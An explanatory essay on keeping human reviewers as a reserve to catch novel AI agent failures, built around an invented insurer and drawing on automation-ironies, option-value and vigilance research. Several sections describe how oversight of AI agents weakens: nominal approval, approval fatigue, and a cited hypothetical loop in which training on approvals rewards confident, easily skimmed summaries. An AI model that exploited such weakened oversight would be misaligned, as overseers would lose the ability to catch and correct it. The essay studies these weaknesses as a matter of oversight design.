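# Human review as a reserve for catching new kinds of AI failure and reversing course

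## What human review is meant to keep in reserve

Organisations that hand work to automated systems often keep people on to watch those systems and step in, which researchers and regulators call human oversight. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define it as deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a given task, and that requires people to monitor the system and intervene when needed. The European Union's AI Act mandates it for systems it classes as high-risk. People give quite different reasons for wanting oversight, and the reason determines what reviewers must be able to do.

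One reason for human review is to keep people in reserve who can notice a new kind of failure, stop the automated system and run the work another way.

Suppose an insurer's staff used to settle household and motor claims themselves, and the insurer now uses an AI agent, an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction between steps. For each claim, the agent opens the policy, reads the photographs and invoices, asks the customer for anything missing, compares the repair estimate with past prices, and pays or refuses. It settles 10,000 claims a day. Most of the old claims staff have gone, and some remain as reviewers. Could those reviewers act as a reserve, able to catch new kinds of failure and reverse course?

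### The argument in steps

The case for keeping them runs like this:

1. The agent will at some point fail in a way that nobody listed in advance.
2. Some of those failures will cost a lot, or will spread widely before anyone acts.
3. People who still know the work can notice such a failure, stop the agent and settle claims themselves.
4. If the insurer loses those people, or lets their knowledge lapse, it also loses the choice of going back.

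The easiest claim to defend is that AI agents will fail in ways nobody has listed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that developers build agents to work without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can write down every sequence of actions and how each might go wrong. Testing behaviour over many steps also costs far more than testing single answers. The errors that get through are novel failures, kinds of error that nobody built the system's tests or automatic monitors to find. Suppose a pipe bursts in a block of flats and six households claim on their insurance. The insurer's agent sees that the address, date and cause match, treats five of the claims as duplicates, and closes them. The insurer has tests for wrong sums, forged invoices and missing documents, but none for mistaking different households' claims for duplicates.

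New kinds of failure often follow a distribution shift, in which the cases a system handles stop resembling the ones its developers built and tested it on. For the insurer, the cause could be as ordinary as carmakers putting sensors in bumpers, which makes repairs after a light knock cost several times what past prices suggest.

Hospitals may have encountered a new kind of AI failure in the spring of 2020. Many use the Epic Sepsis Model, software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted its alerts around each hospital's first COVID-19 case. Three weeks before that case, 9% of patients set off an alert on a given day; three weeks after it, 21% did. Alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. At the University of Michigan, nurses complained of too many alerts,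 and the university paused them within a month of its first COVID-19 admission. It could do this without having predicted the pandemic. It is unclear whether the model was failing, since Wong and colleagues did not measure its accuracy, and the patients who remained after hospitals cancelled routine surgery were sicker on average.

The argument about cost rests mostly on scale. A clerk who misreads the burst-pipe claims wrongly refuses a few families. An agent that handles 10,000 claims a day repeats the mistake whenever the pattern recurs. If one claim in a hundred fits the pattern, the agent wrongly refuses 100 customers a day, or 3,000 in a month.

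In *When Not to Automate*, a proposal from a research group at the bank Santander, Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica (2026) argue that the backup should be people rather than a second AI system, because AI systems tend to fail together under new or ambiguous conditions, while people fail differently. I think this is true only of reviewers who form their own view of a case.

 

A reviewer who agrees with the agent's summary repeats the agent's mistakes. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept an automated aid's output and miss what it does not flag.

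The last step, that the choice to go back disappears, is a little too strong. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues treat the loss of tacit knowledge, the judgement that people build through years of practice and cannot fully write down, as effectively irreversible, but they rate manual fallbacks as recoverable at high cost. Both ratings come from discussion within their group, not measurement. An insurer that had dismissed its claims staff could presumably hire and train new ones, but this would take months, while customers with water damage waited. Economists use the term option value for the value of keeping a choice open until more is known, when one of the alternatives is hard to undo. *Predictive Assistance and the Temporal Dynamics of Exploratory Compression* (2026) applies the term here, arguing that automation can improve what an organisation does today while wearing down its ability to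 do something different later. Whether the option is worth keeping depends on how often such failures happen and how much damage they do.

### Two other reasons to keep a reviewer

*Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023), a study of how law uses human reviewers, distinguishes nine roles that a person in an automated process may play. Three are relevant to the insurer, and people easily confuse them.

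The most familiar job of human review is correcting everyday errors. Michigan's unemployment agency used a system called MIDAS to flag benefit fraud, send out questionnaires, and take money from wages and tax refunds without human involvement. Crootof and colleagues report that a later audit found 93% of these automated fraud findings were wrong, compared with 44% of those a human had reviewed. The two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and 44% is still a very high error rate. But this work regularly produces results that a manager can count.

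Human review also provides accountability, since someone has to answer to the customer, a court or a regulator for a refused claim. A person can fill that role without being able to spot errors, which is dangerous. Gaube and colleagues warn that poorly designed oversight makes people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to prevent it, and so creates an illusion of control.

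The reserve corresponds to what Crootof and colleagues call a resilience role, in which a person acts as a backstop when the automated system breaks down, or stops it in an emergency. On this argument, a reviewer who adds nothing on an ordinary day may still be worth keeping. If the agent became more accurate than the insurer's reviewers, and they found nothing worth correcting all spring, a manager who counts corrections would cut the team. That would be a fair judgement about everyday errors, but it would leave open whether anyone could cope with the burst-pipe refusals in June.

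This also makes the argument easy to abuse, since people can use it to excuse any reviewer who never finds anything. Anyone who makes the argument should give some evidence that the reserve exists.

Keeping human review as a reserve avoids one common objection. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a human in the loop as often impractical, because some decisions come too fast for anyone to check, as in chat applications with millions of users. This is a strong objection to having people check every output, but a reserve only requires enough people looking closely at enough cases to see that something has changed.

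### Four conditions

On the day of the failure, four things have to hold together:

- Somebody notices. A reviewer reads enough refusals, closely enough, to wonder why neighbours in one building keep getting the same letter.
- The skill is there. Reviewers can tell a sound settlement from a bad one without the agent's help, and can settle a claim from the bare file.
- Someone may halt the agent. This means a recognised right, with the practical means, to stop it without first winning an argument about it.
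- A fallback operation exists, another way of doing the work that takes over once the agent stops. It needs staff, forms, access to the payment system and some plan for the queue.

Strength in one condition does not make up for the absence of another. A skilled reviewer without authority can write memos about the refusals but cannot stop them. Gaube and colleagues make a narrower version of this point, that intervening takes both the understanding to see that action is needed and the control to carry it out. As a rough illustration, if each condition held nine times in ten, independently of the others, all four would hold only about two times in three. The conditions are probably not independent, because a single round of staff cuts can damage all of them at once.

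The fallback matters more for some kinds of work than others. Stopping the insurer's agent for an hour harms almost nobody, but after a week-long stop, 70,000 claims are waiting.

Noticing is the condition that organisations can most easily lose while their paperwork stays in order. In nominal review, a person formally approves an output without examining it closely enough to find an error. ProPublica, a news organisation, reported from internal documents that doctors at the US health insurer Cigna denied over 300,000 payment requests in two months of 2022, through a system that let them reject claims without opening the patient's file. They spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, or about 100 hours in total. Members of Cigna's health plans sued. The company says it uses technology to verify coding, according to The Hospitalist, a magazine for hospital doctors. At 1.2 seconds a claim,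 one employee would need three hours and twenty minutes to approve everything the invented insurer's agent does in a day.

Its process diagram would then show a human decision on every claim. Gan and Gan (2026), in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*, argue that such a diagram does not answer the real question of whether those people can still recognise the relevant errors and will keep that ability until help or training arrives. European data-protection law already has a similar requirement. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* explains that regulators do not accept a token reviewer and expect a person with the authority to overrule the decision and the knowledge to weigh the data behind it.

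### Bainbridge's difficulty

The conditions would be hard to meet even if skill and attention did not decline. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge gave the first full explanation of why they do: automation removes the practice that its human backup depends on. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, was writing mainly about control rooms in the process industries. Strauch, in a 2017 tribute also titled *Ironies of Automation*, notes that Wiener and Curry had raised similar worries about aircraft flight decks three years before her, including the loss of operating skill.

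Her reasoning starts with the designer, who sees the operator as unreliable and automates as much as possible. The operator keeps the tasks the designer could not work out how to automate, including taking over when things go wrong. But physical skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be inexperienced. Knowledge of how the process behaves develops through use and feedback, and people retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. Classroom teaching without practical exercises does little to replace either. The operator also needs to know what the plant is doing at that moment. Manual operators would come into the control room a quarter to half an hour early to find out, but an operator responding to an alarm has had no such chance. Since something is probably wrong with the process by then, the job demands more skill than usual.

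Watching does not keep people attentive either. Bainbridge cites studies of vigilance in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happened. The classic remedy is to require the operator to keep a log, but she observes that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are, which is the same kind of nominal review seen at Cigna forty years later.

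Former manual operators monitored the automated plants of her day, and she reports a worry that the plants were "riding on their skills", which later generations could not be expected to have. The insurer's first reviewers settled claims for years before they became reviewers. Checking their ability in the agent's first year will probably give reassuring results, but the insurer will learn little from it about a reviewer it hires in year five who has never settled a claim.

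Bainbridge suggested a period of hands-on control in each shift, or simulator practice where that is impossible. She also noted that nobody can simulate an unknown fault, so training can only teach general strategies for solving problems. This makes it hard to calculate how much skill to keep. Gan and Gan, for instance, model how an organisation maintains its ability to check for an error it can specify beforehand, but the reserve exists largely for errors it cannot specify.

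Part of the problem she describes is less serious for an insurer. The operators she wrote about might have only minutes or seconds to act, and she thought that people working without time pressure could be impressive problem solvers. A claims reviewer can usually spend an hour on an unusual file. Her paper is also short and mostly conceptual, and later research has had to establish how quickly people lose their skills.

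Mitchell and colleagues make the same charge about AI agents in their August 2026 position paper, arguing that "oversight degrades the overseer". They add problems that Bainbridge's plants did not have. The person overseeing an agent is often also its user, who clicks through repeated permission requests until approval fatigue makes the clicking automatic. The agent meanwhile produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than anyone can read them. Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a possible feedback loop, though they do not claim to have observed it. If developers treat approvals as evidence of success and train on them, a tired overseer's approvals reward confident summaries that are easy to skim, which make the next approval even easier.

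They answer the objection that people will adapt, as they did to search engines, by arguing that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user must authorise as they unfold. They accept that better explanations and logs would help, but doubt that these can be enough, because an overseer needs the same weakened capacities to use them. Others expect oversight to become unnecessary once developers have aligned AI systems with human intentions. Mitchell and colleagues call this an assumption about capabilities that nobody has yet demonstrated. The insurer's case suggests a further reply. An agent can close five genuine claims as duplicates without having bad aims, because it has met a situation that its developers did not think of, and better aims would not help it recognise this.

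The adaptation objection is stronger. Much of the evidence that Mitchell and colleagues cite comes from older kinds of automation, chatbot users, and developers' accounts of their own fatigue, so the size of the effect on people who review agents' work for a living remains uncertain.

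## Deciding whether the reserve is worth its cost

The insurer cannot wait for researchers to settle how fast reviewers lose their skills, because it pays those reviewers every month and its finance director will want to know what it gets for the money. Economists developed a way to answer this kind of question in the 1970s, during debates about forests.

### Option value and its sources

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, considered wild land that development would destroy for good. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, considered a ring road around Paris that threatened public forests. An ordinary cost-benefit study would approve the road if its value exceeded the estimated average value of the forest. Arrow, Fisher and Henry showed that this method approves the road too often, even for a planner who does not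 mind risk. It ignores the fact that a planner who waits can still build next year, with more information, but cannot get the forest back after building.

*Quasi-option value*, a chapter in the OECD's guide to cost-benefit analysis, illustrates the value of waiting with invented numbers. A planner who waits before deciding whether to preserve or develop a forest finds out how valuable it is. Preserving it is worth 320 in total if it turns out to be precious and only 60 if ordinary, while developing it late is worth 140 either way. The planner who waited can get 320 in the first case and 140 in the second. A planner who had promised to preserve the forest forever would get only 60 if it proved ordinary, and one who had already cleared it could never get the 320.

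A 1994 book by the economists Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to business investment. A company that sinks money into a factory gives up the chance to wait and see. The OECD quotes their conclusion that this lost option "must be included as part of the cost of the investment".

The argument works only if three things are true:

- The outcome is uncertain.
- One of the choices is hard to undo.
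- Information will arrive later, and the decision-maker will be able to act on it.

An insurer that dismisses its claims staff can't easily reverse the decision. The insurer may not yet know whether its AI agent has a systemic flaw, a fault that affects thousands of decisions at once, but a year of operation might reveal one.

People tend to forget the condition about information. According to the OECD's chapter, a decision-maker who cannot reduce their ignorance gains nothing by delaying. An insurer whose reviewers spend 1.2 seconds on each claim, as Cigna's doctors did, will know no more about its agent after a year of waiting.

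Li (2026), in *Metis AI*, applies this theory to AI and concludes that systems built to maximise expected value will commit to irreversible actions too early. That seems too strong, because the OECD's planner also compares expected values and gets the right answer by including waiting among the choices. Managers go wrong when they consider only keeping everyone or dismissing everyone, and leave out the option of keeping some people for a year and then deciding.

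### Two years at the insurer

Suppose dismissing all the reviewers saves the insurer 10 million a year. Suppose also that there is a 10% chance of a systemic flaw appearing in year two, similar to the burst-pipe refusals but affecting all its home insurance. If nobody can take over, the flaw costs a net 120 million.

Keeping a reserve costs 4 million in year one, which leaves a saving of 6 million. In year two the insurer finds out whether there is a flaw. If there is none, it drops the reserve and saves the full 10 million. If there is one, its staff go back to settling claims by hand, and it saves nothing that year.

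| Choice in year one | Year one | Year two, no flaw (90%) | Year two, flaw (10%) | Expected total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dismiss all reviewers | 10 | 10 | −120 | 7 |
| Keep a reserve that works | 6 | 10 | 0 | 15 |
| Keep a reserve on paper only | 6 | 10 | −120 | 3 |

The expected total is 10 + 9 − 12 = 7 million for dismissal and 6 + 9 = 15 million for a working reserve. The 8 million difference is the option value in Dixit and Pindyck's sense, which is how much more the insurer can expect to make by keeping the choice open than by making the best now-or-never decision, here dismissal.

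*What's the Option?* (Traeger, 2013) shows that Arrow, Fisher and Henry measured something slightly different, which is how much learning adds once the decision-maker has chosen to wait. Suppose the insurer kept its reviewers in year one but learned nothing. In year two it could dismiss them and expect to lose 3 million (9 − 12), or go back to manual work as a precaution and save nothing. Going back to manual work is better, and gives 6 million over the two years, compared with 15 million if the insurer learns. Finding out about the flaw in time therefore adds 9 million.

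Reserves sometimes fail. Let *r* be the probability that the reserve works when the insurer needs it. The insurer pays the 4 million either way but avoids the expected loss of 12 million only with probability *r*, so the reserve is worth 3 + 12*r* million. It beats dismissal when *r* is above one third. A reserve that exists only on paper has *r* = 0 and is worth 3 million, which is 4 million less than having none.

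A one-in-three chance is harder to reach than it sounds, because *r* is the probability that all four conditions hold together. Suppose reviewers have a 0.7 chance of noticing the flaw and a 0.7 chance of having the skill to settle claims. Suppose also that they have a 0.8 chance of having the authority to halt the agent and a 0.8 chance of having a fallback operation to switch to. If these are independent, *r* is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.31. The reserve is then worth 6.8 million, slightly less than dismissal, even though each condition is likely to hold on its own. If the chance of noticing rose to 0.8, *r* would be 0.36 and the reserve would be worth keeping.

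With the same four figures, *r* could be as high as 0.7 if the conditions tend to fail together, or close to zero if they fail on different occasions. Only a test of the whole chain can narrow this range.

The 10% is the least trustworthy number here, because nobody has a track record for failures that nobody listed. The calculation is more useful in reverse. A reserve is worth its cost when

$$r \times p \times L > c,$$

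where *p* is the chance of a systemic flaw, *L* is the loss the reserve would prevent and *c* is what the reserve costs. With a loss of 120 million and a cost of 4 million, even a perfect reserve needs the chance of a flaw to be above one in thirty. At *r* = 0.6 it needs to be above about one in eighteen. A board can argue about whether a flaw that large is likelier than that, which is easier than agreeing on a probability from nothing.

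The size of the loss deserves the most attention. The OECD describes a study by Bulte and colleagues of forest clearance in Costa Rica, in which the extra value from waiting and learning mattered much less than ordinary questions about what the forest was worth. It adds that there are too few such studies to know whether this is typical. For the insurer, though, halving the estimated loss of 120 million doubles the *r* it needs, from one third to two thirds.

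The example also favors the reserve by assuming that the insurer can drop it after a year. That makes sense only if year two settles whether the agent is flawed, but carmakers will keep redesigning bumpers. If the risk recurs every year, the insurer pays about 4 million every year to avoid an expected loss of 12*r* million. The threshold is the same, but the insurer has to keep paying for the reserve indefinitely.

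### What reviewers cost on ordinary days

The 4 million is mostly wages. A reserve can also slow work and add mistakes. A reviewer who checks a claim before payment makes an honest customer wait. Where the agent is better than the reviewer, overruling it will on average replace a right answer with a wrong one.

Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026), in *Managing the Human Fallback*, give a simple formula for the loss of accuracy. Let α be the share of work the AI system gets right by itself, *s* the share the worker gets right unaided, *h* the share of the work routed through the worker, and δ the worker's influence on the result. The combined share of correct work is

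$$\alpha + \delta h (s - \alpha).$$

Suppose the insurer's agent settles 95% of claims correctly, its reviewers settle 85% correctly, and δ is 0.5. If every claim goes through a reviewer, accuracy falls to 90%, which adds 500 wrong settlements a day out of 10,000. Sending one claim in ten through a reviewer adds 50. Reviewers can practise without lowering accuracy if they settle a sample of claims separately, after the agent has paid, so the only cost is their wages.

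Vaccaro and colleagues published the best-known evidence for this loss in 2024, in a meta-analysis of many experiments. As Singh and colleagues summarise it, people and AI systems working together often did worse than the better of the two alone, especially when the AI was stronger. Newer systems have since overtaken the ones in those experiments, so their averages are not a reliable description of people working with AI agents today. If the same pattern still holds, the loss has probably grown, since in the formula it increases with the gap between the system and the person.

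Singh and colleagues cite other studies that suggest why combining people with AI disappoints. Agarwal and colleagues (2023) found that radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight and combined them badly with their own knowledge. In a randomised trial by Goh and colleagues (2024), doctors with access to a language model reasoned no better about diagnoses, although the model did well alone. More recently, Brynjolfsson and colleagues (2025) found that generative AI made customer-support staff more productive on average, with the largest gains among the less experienced and a small decline in quality among the most skilled. De Véricourt and Gürkan (2026) argue on theoretical grounds that people overrule AI poorly because they can check it in a biased way, and so may never learn whether it is better than they are.

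These results all measure average accuracy, so they are little help in judging cases like the burst-pipe claims. But they are a reason to give reviewers little power over ordinary claims.

### How hard it would be to go back

If the insurer could rebuild its claims department in a week, it would have little reason to keep one. More generally, the investment theory paper *The Odd Notion of “Reversible Investment”* shows that uncertainty has no effect on when a company should make an investment it can fully reverse. Suppose an outside firm of claims handlers could step in quickly enough to cut the loss from 120 million to 30 million. The reserve would then prevent an expected loss of 3 million, less than its cost of 4 million.

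How hard it is to go back may depend on how far the organisation has let things slide. Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to handle unfamiliar problems as a stock, *z*, between 0 and 1. Exploratory work, such as diagnosing a problem or testing alternatives, builds the stock up, and it runs down when people stop doing such work. Where *s* now stands for the amount of exploratory work, the stock changes over time at the rate

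$$\eta s z^{\gamma}(1-z) - \rho(1-s)z.$$

Here η sets how fast exploration builds the stock, and ρ sets how fast the stock decays. Battu assumes that γ is greater than 1, which means that the stock gets harder to rebuild as it shrinks. That could be true of an insurer, since new claims staff learn mostly from experienced ones.

The assumption produces a tipping point. With Battu's illustrative values, the stock, measured from 0 to 1, settles at about 0.95 without AI assistance and at 0.71 when AI intensity is 0.5. At an intensity of about 0.58, it settles at 0.5. Beyond that, the only stable level is zero, so the stock falls to zero. If it falls far enough, removing the AI does not restore it, and the organisation has to retrain people.

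This result comes from a model whose figures Battu says are uncalibrated. It is also less alarming than it sounds, because in the same illustration the stock recovers once the AI is gone, unless it has fallen below about 0.05. The permanent loss therefore applies to an insurer that has had no practising claims staff for a long time, not to one whose staff are out of practice. If γ were below 1, recovery would be smooth. The model also leaves out the labour market. An insurer might be able to hire skilled staff it failed to train itself, as long as other insurers are still training them, but not if they all automate in the same few years.

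An organisation can also gradually lose the ability to reverse course as it automates one task after another. Rodríguez Arias and colleagues, who proposed the Santander protocol, call this automation debt. Each task looks safe to automate, but automating them all leaves nobody who can run the process. They measure the share of working time that goes to automated tasks and raise a warning at 80%. In their example, a bank triggers the warning by automating all five steps of granting a loan.

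However, the protocol cancels its warning if regulation requires a human at any step, on the grounds that the bank still has a point from which to recover. In the second version of the example, a person supervises the underwriting step because the law requires it. The share of automated time falls to exactly 80%, and the protocol raises no warning. This exception is hard to accept because a person can meet a legal duty to sign without looking at the work, and that kind of review cannot help anyone reverse course.

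### Cheaper substitutes

A second, automated checker might make human reviewers unnecessary. If it worked independently of the agent and had a 70% chance of catching a systemic flaw early enough to prevent all the damage, the remaining expected loss would be 3.6 million, less than the cost of the reserve.

The checker has to fail on different cases from the agent, which is hard to achieve. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, warn that using AI to verify AI creates false confidence. A checker that learned from the same old repair bills as the agent would also misjudge a bumper full of sensors. A count of refusals per address would have caught the burst-pipe error, but only if someone had thought of it beforehand.

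A checker also cannot settle the claims once the agent has stopped. More plausibly, it helps with noticing and leaves the other three conditions unchanged. If it raised the chance of noticing from 0.7 to 0.95, *r* would rise from 0.31 to 0.43, and the reserve would be worth 8.1 million before the cost of the checker. So a good checker can make a slightly too expensive reserve worth keeping, provided that relying on it does not weaken the reviewers' own skill.

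Some services need almost no reserve because the organisation can switch them off. If the insurer's agent wrote its customer newsletter, someone would have to notice if it started producing nonsense and have the right to stop it, but nobody would need to be ready to write the newsletter by hand at short notice. Claims need a larger reserve, but the insurer could reduce it by paying every claim below some modest sum without checking it while the agent is off. It would lose money to fraud and exaggeration, but it would need fewer trained people to handle the remaining claims.

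### Better AI and the value of human skill

Vendors will keep telling the insurer that the agent has improved, and managers may take this as a reason to cut the reserve. Singh and colleagues distinguish capability, which is how good the system's output is when it works, from reliability, which is the probability that it works. An agent becomes more capable when it goes from 95% to 98% correct on normal claims, and more reliable when it meets fewer situations it cannot handle.

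The model covers two periods. A firm with an AI system that outperforms its workers decides how much of the work to route through each worker. The more it routes, the less it produces now and the more skill the worker has in the next period, when the system might fail. If workers cannot leave, the firm picks a target level of skill, just enough for someone to take over, and gives the most hands-on work to the least skilled, because they gain the most from it and their wages are lower.

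That target depends on how often the system will fail, not on how good it will be when it works, because a worker's skill affects the second period's output only when the system is down. Similarly, the annual saving of 10 million is not part of the insurer's condition for keeping a reserve, so a larger saving from a more capable agent would not affect whether to keep one. Evidence that systemic flaws have become rarer would be a reason to cut the reserve, but a higher score on ordinary claims would not.

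Reliability also makes the skill more expensive to keep. In the model, a worker learns by handling cases alongside the AI system and by taking over when it fails, and loses skill when the system does the work. The share of work that has to pass through the worker just to keep skill level is

$$h^{c} = \frac{\gamma}{\phi\pi + \gamma},$$

where π is the probability that the system fails, φ is the rate of learning and γ is now the rate at which skill erodes. Singh and colleagues use 0.5 for learning and 0.3 for erosion in their illustrations. With those values, a worker has to take part in 57% of the work if the system fails 45% of the time, in 92% if it fails 5% of the time, and in 98% if it fails 1% of the time. At that point the firm has hardly automated anything.

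The firm in the model therefore stops paying for anyone's skill before then. With the figures from the main single-firm illustration, it stops once it expects the system to fail less than about 10% of the time.

The insurer should not copy that conclusion, for two opposing reasons. A failure in the model costs only the output lost in that period, while the insurer's flaw costs twelve times what the agent saves in a year, so skill is more valuable to the insurer than to the firm in the model. But when the system in the model fails, it visibly stops and the worker takes over. Nobody has to notice a system closing genuine claims as duplicates while appearing to work normally, so the model covers only the value of skill when the other three conditions are already met.

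The steep rise in the cost of upkeep also depends on how people learn in the model. Workers practise by taking part in AI-assisted work and by covering for failures, so they learn little from a system that hardly ever fails. Bainbridge proposed scheduling hands-on work whether or not anything had gone wrong, but the model doesn't include that option. If scheduled practice works, keeping workers skilled alongside a reliable agent need not cost so much.

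### Why a firm may keep too little

The calculation so far assumes that the insurer bears the whole 120 million loss, but much of it would fall on customers who pay for a flooded flat themselves or give up after the second letter. Suppose the insurer's share is 30 million, in repayments, fines and lost business. Dismissing the reviewers is then worth 10 + 9 − 3 = 16 million to the insurer and a perfect reserve 15 million, so it dismisses them. For the insurer and its customers together, the figures are still 7 million and 15 million. Even a perfect reserve would pay off for the insurer only if it bore more than 40 million, a third of the damage.

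In Catalini and colleagues' theory of an economy run by AI agents, the central market failure is that a firm deploying agents whose work nobody has verified keeps the gains and spreads the risk over everyone else. Careless deployment can therefore be rational for each firm. They recommend liability rules that make firms pay for rare, large losses. Battu similarly finds that firms will adopt more AI than is best for society when AI replaces exploratory work. This follows almost directly from the assumption that firms put less weight on future adaptability than society does. Society's weight is about seventeen times the firm's in Battu's illustration, but Battu claims only that society's is larger. We don't know how large the gap is for a real insurer, and it probably depends more on the courts and the regulator than on anything in these models.

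Another reason is that trained people can leave. The economist Gary Becker argued in 1962 that a competitive firm has no reason to pay for training in skills that are equally useful at other firms, since the worker can take them to a rival or demand a wage that reflects them. Claims handling is such a skill, so the insurer may spend its 4 million training people who end up in another insurer's reserve.

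Singh and colleagues let workers choose between two identical firms that pay the same wage. If workers care little about the skills a job gives them, both firms offer less hands-on work than a single employer would. If they care a lot, a firm may offer more hands-on work to recruit them. One firm may also train people while the other relies on hiring them.

Recruitment also changes who gets the practice. A firm that only wants a fallback trains its weakest workers, but a firm competing for staff in the model's final period gives hands-on work to workers whose skill is already close to the AI system's. The firm loses less output when these workers do the work themselves, and extra skill raises their wages more. This is a problem for an insurer worried about year five, because beginners get the least practice. Catalini and colleagues describe a similar problem in the wider economy, the "missing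 junior loop", in which firms that automate entry-level work remove the jobs where people would have learned the skills to check the machines later. Their account is also theoretical, and it does not establish how quickly the supply of experienced people would run out.

If a regulator required every insurer to employ reviewers, the rule would fix less than it seems to. An insurer that expects to bear only 30 million of the damage would still have no financial reason to employ reviewers who could do the job, and it could comply for less money by hiring reviewers in name only.

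## Choosing how much to review so that a new kind of failure is noticed

The insurer's reviewers can read only some of the agent's 10,000 daily claims properly, so someone has to decide how many they read and which ones. Suppose a new kind of failure affects one claim in 1,000, causing ten bad decisions a day. Reviewers read a random 1% of claims, or 100 a day, and recognise the error in half of the affected claims they read. On average, they find one every 20 days, after the agent has made about 200 bad decisions. A single odd refusal looks like a slip. If reviewers need to find three before they suspect a pattern, that takes an average of 60 days, and the agent makes about 600 bad decisions in that time.

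### What a random sample can find

Let *f* be the share of claims that people review and *d* the detection rate, the share of real errors that a reviewer flags. The average number of bad decisions before the reviewers find the *k*th error is

$$\frac{k}{f d}.$$

The formula gives the same number of harmed customers however rare the failure is. A failure that affects one claim in 10,000 takes 200 days to find instead of 20, but it still harms about 200 customers first. The insurer can therefore set its review rate by deciding how many harmed customers it will accept before anyone notices the failure. To cut that number from 200 to 50 at the same detection rate, it would have to review 4% of claims, which takes four times the staff.

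These are averages. Finds arrive more or less at random, so there is a one in 20 chance that 60 days pass without one, and the same chance that the third find takes more than four months.

One person also has to learn of all three finds. Reading 100 claims for half an hour each takes 50 hours, about a day's work for seven reviewers. Alone, each reviewer would find an affected claim about every 140 days and would have forgotten it by the time the next one appeared. A shared list of odd cases takes almost no effort to keep and makes the 60-day figure possible.

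Most of the time reviewers will find nothing new, and the statistical rule of three estimates how high the error rate could still be. After *n* clean reviews in a row, we can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because, if the rate is *p*, the chance of *n* clean reviews is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *np* is about 3. After 3,000 clean reviews, a month's work for the insurer, the rate is probably below one in 1,000. If reviewers miss half of all errors, the limit doubles to one in 500, which still allows up to 20 bad decisions a day. If they catch only one error in a hundred, because they are approving claims without reading them, the same 3,000 reviews rule out only error rates above 10%.

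The rule also assumes that the error rate stayed the same all month. If carmakers changed their bumpers on day 21, only the last 1,000 reviews provide evidence about the new bumpers. At a 50% detection rate, they show only that the failure affects fewer than about one claim in 170.

### Three ways to spend fifty hours

Reading 100 claims for 30 minutes each takes 50 hours. In the same time, the reviewers could look at all 10,000 for 18 seconds each. The table gives the average time to the first find, assuming that reviewers catch half of the errors visible at the speed they are working.

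| Use of 50 staff hours a day | Failure visible at a glance | Failure visible only in depth |
|---|---|---|
| 100 random claims, 30 minutes each | 20 days | 20 days |
| All 10,000 claims, 18 seconds each | First day | Never |
| 60 random and 20 high-risk claims in depth, 2,000 at 18 seconds | About 1 day | 25 to 33 days |

Quick review covers 100 times as many claims, so it finds a failure sooner whenever its detection rate is more than a hundredth of the rate for slow review, which here means above 0.5%. It still can't catch some failures. In the burst-pipe case, the address, date and cause all match, and a reviewer with 18 seconds has no reason to open the neighbours' files. If reviewers also wrongly flag 1% of sound claims, they create about 100 false alarms a day alongside perhaps five real finds, and examining each flagged claim for half an hour would take another 50 hours.

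Managers often prefer to send reviewers the claims that look risky, such as large payments or those where the agent reports low confidence. This makes sense for average accuracy. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that the best policy was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and leave the uncertain ones to people. But a new kind of failure may well occur where the agent is confident. The burst-pipe duplicates would probably have had high confidence scores, so this policy would have kept them from reviewers.

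In the last row of the table, reviewers split their hours between random and high-risk claims. If the risk score is unrelated to the new failure, the 20 high-risk claims are as good as random ones, and the reviewers need 25 days. If the failure affects only claims with a low risk score, they need 33. If half of the affected claims are among the 500 riskiest of the day, they need about eight. Compared with spending every hour on in-depth random review, the split takes up to two weeks longer in the first two cases and nearly three weeks less in the third. The rule of three applies only to the random part of the sample, because finding no failures among high-risk claims is not evidence about the rest.

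The in-depth sample should also include some groups of related claims, such as every claim from one building or one repair shop. A reviewer who reads a single burst-pipe refusal will probably think it reasonable, but one who reads all six from the building will see that they involve six different kitchens. Related claims give less information about the overall error rate, so they should not replace the random sample entirely.

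### Why reviewers miss rare errors

These calculations treat the detection rate as fixed, but people get worse at finding errors when errors are rare.

In 1943 the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British airborne radar operators were missing German submarines, as *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* recounts. In his best-known test, published in 1948, people watched a pointer move round a clock-like dial in regular steps for two hours and reported the occasional double step. They detected fewer double steps as time went on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of 75 years of this research, reports that the decline was robust after the first half hour, in line with the limit that Bainbridge cited. A telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline,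 but urging people to pay attention had no effect.

Researchers still dispute whether people doing vigilance tasks become less able to tell a signal from the background or more reluctant to report one, in which case their false alarms fall too. A 1995 analysis by See and colleagues covered 138 conditions from 42 studies and found a loss of ability in most of them, with an average effect size of 0.71. Thomson and colleagues later objected that people in modern vigilance tasks make so few false alarms that the number can hardly fall, so growing reluctance looks like lost ability. When they added near-miss items that tempted people into false alarms and compared responses to these with responses to real targets, the loss of ability disappeared. Fraulini and colleagues disputed their argument, and a reanalysis of another large data set found momentary lapses of attention instead. Klein and Feltmate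 conclude that several causes operate together. If reviewers have become reluctant, the insurer can tell them to flag doubtful claims and accept more false alarms, but if their attention is lapsing, it needs shorter sessions.

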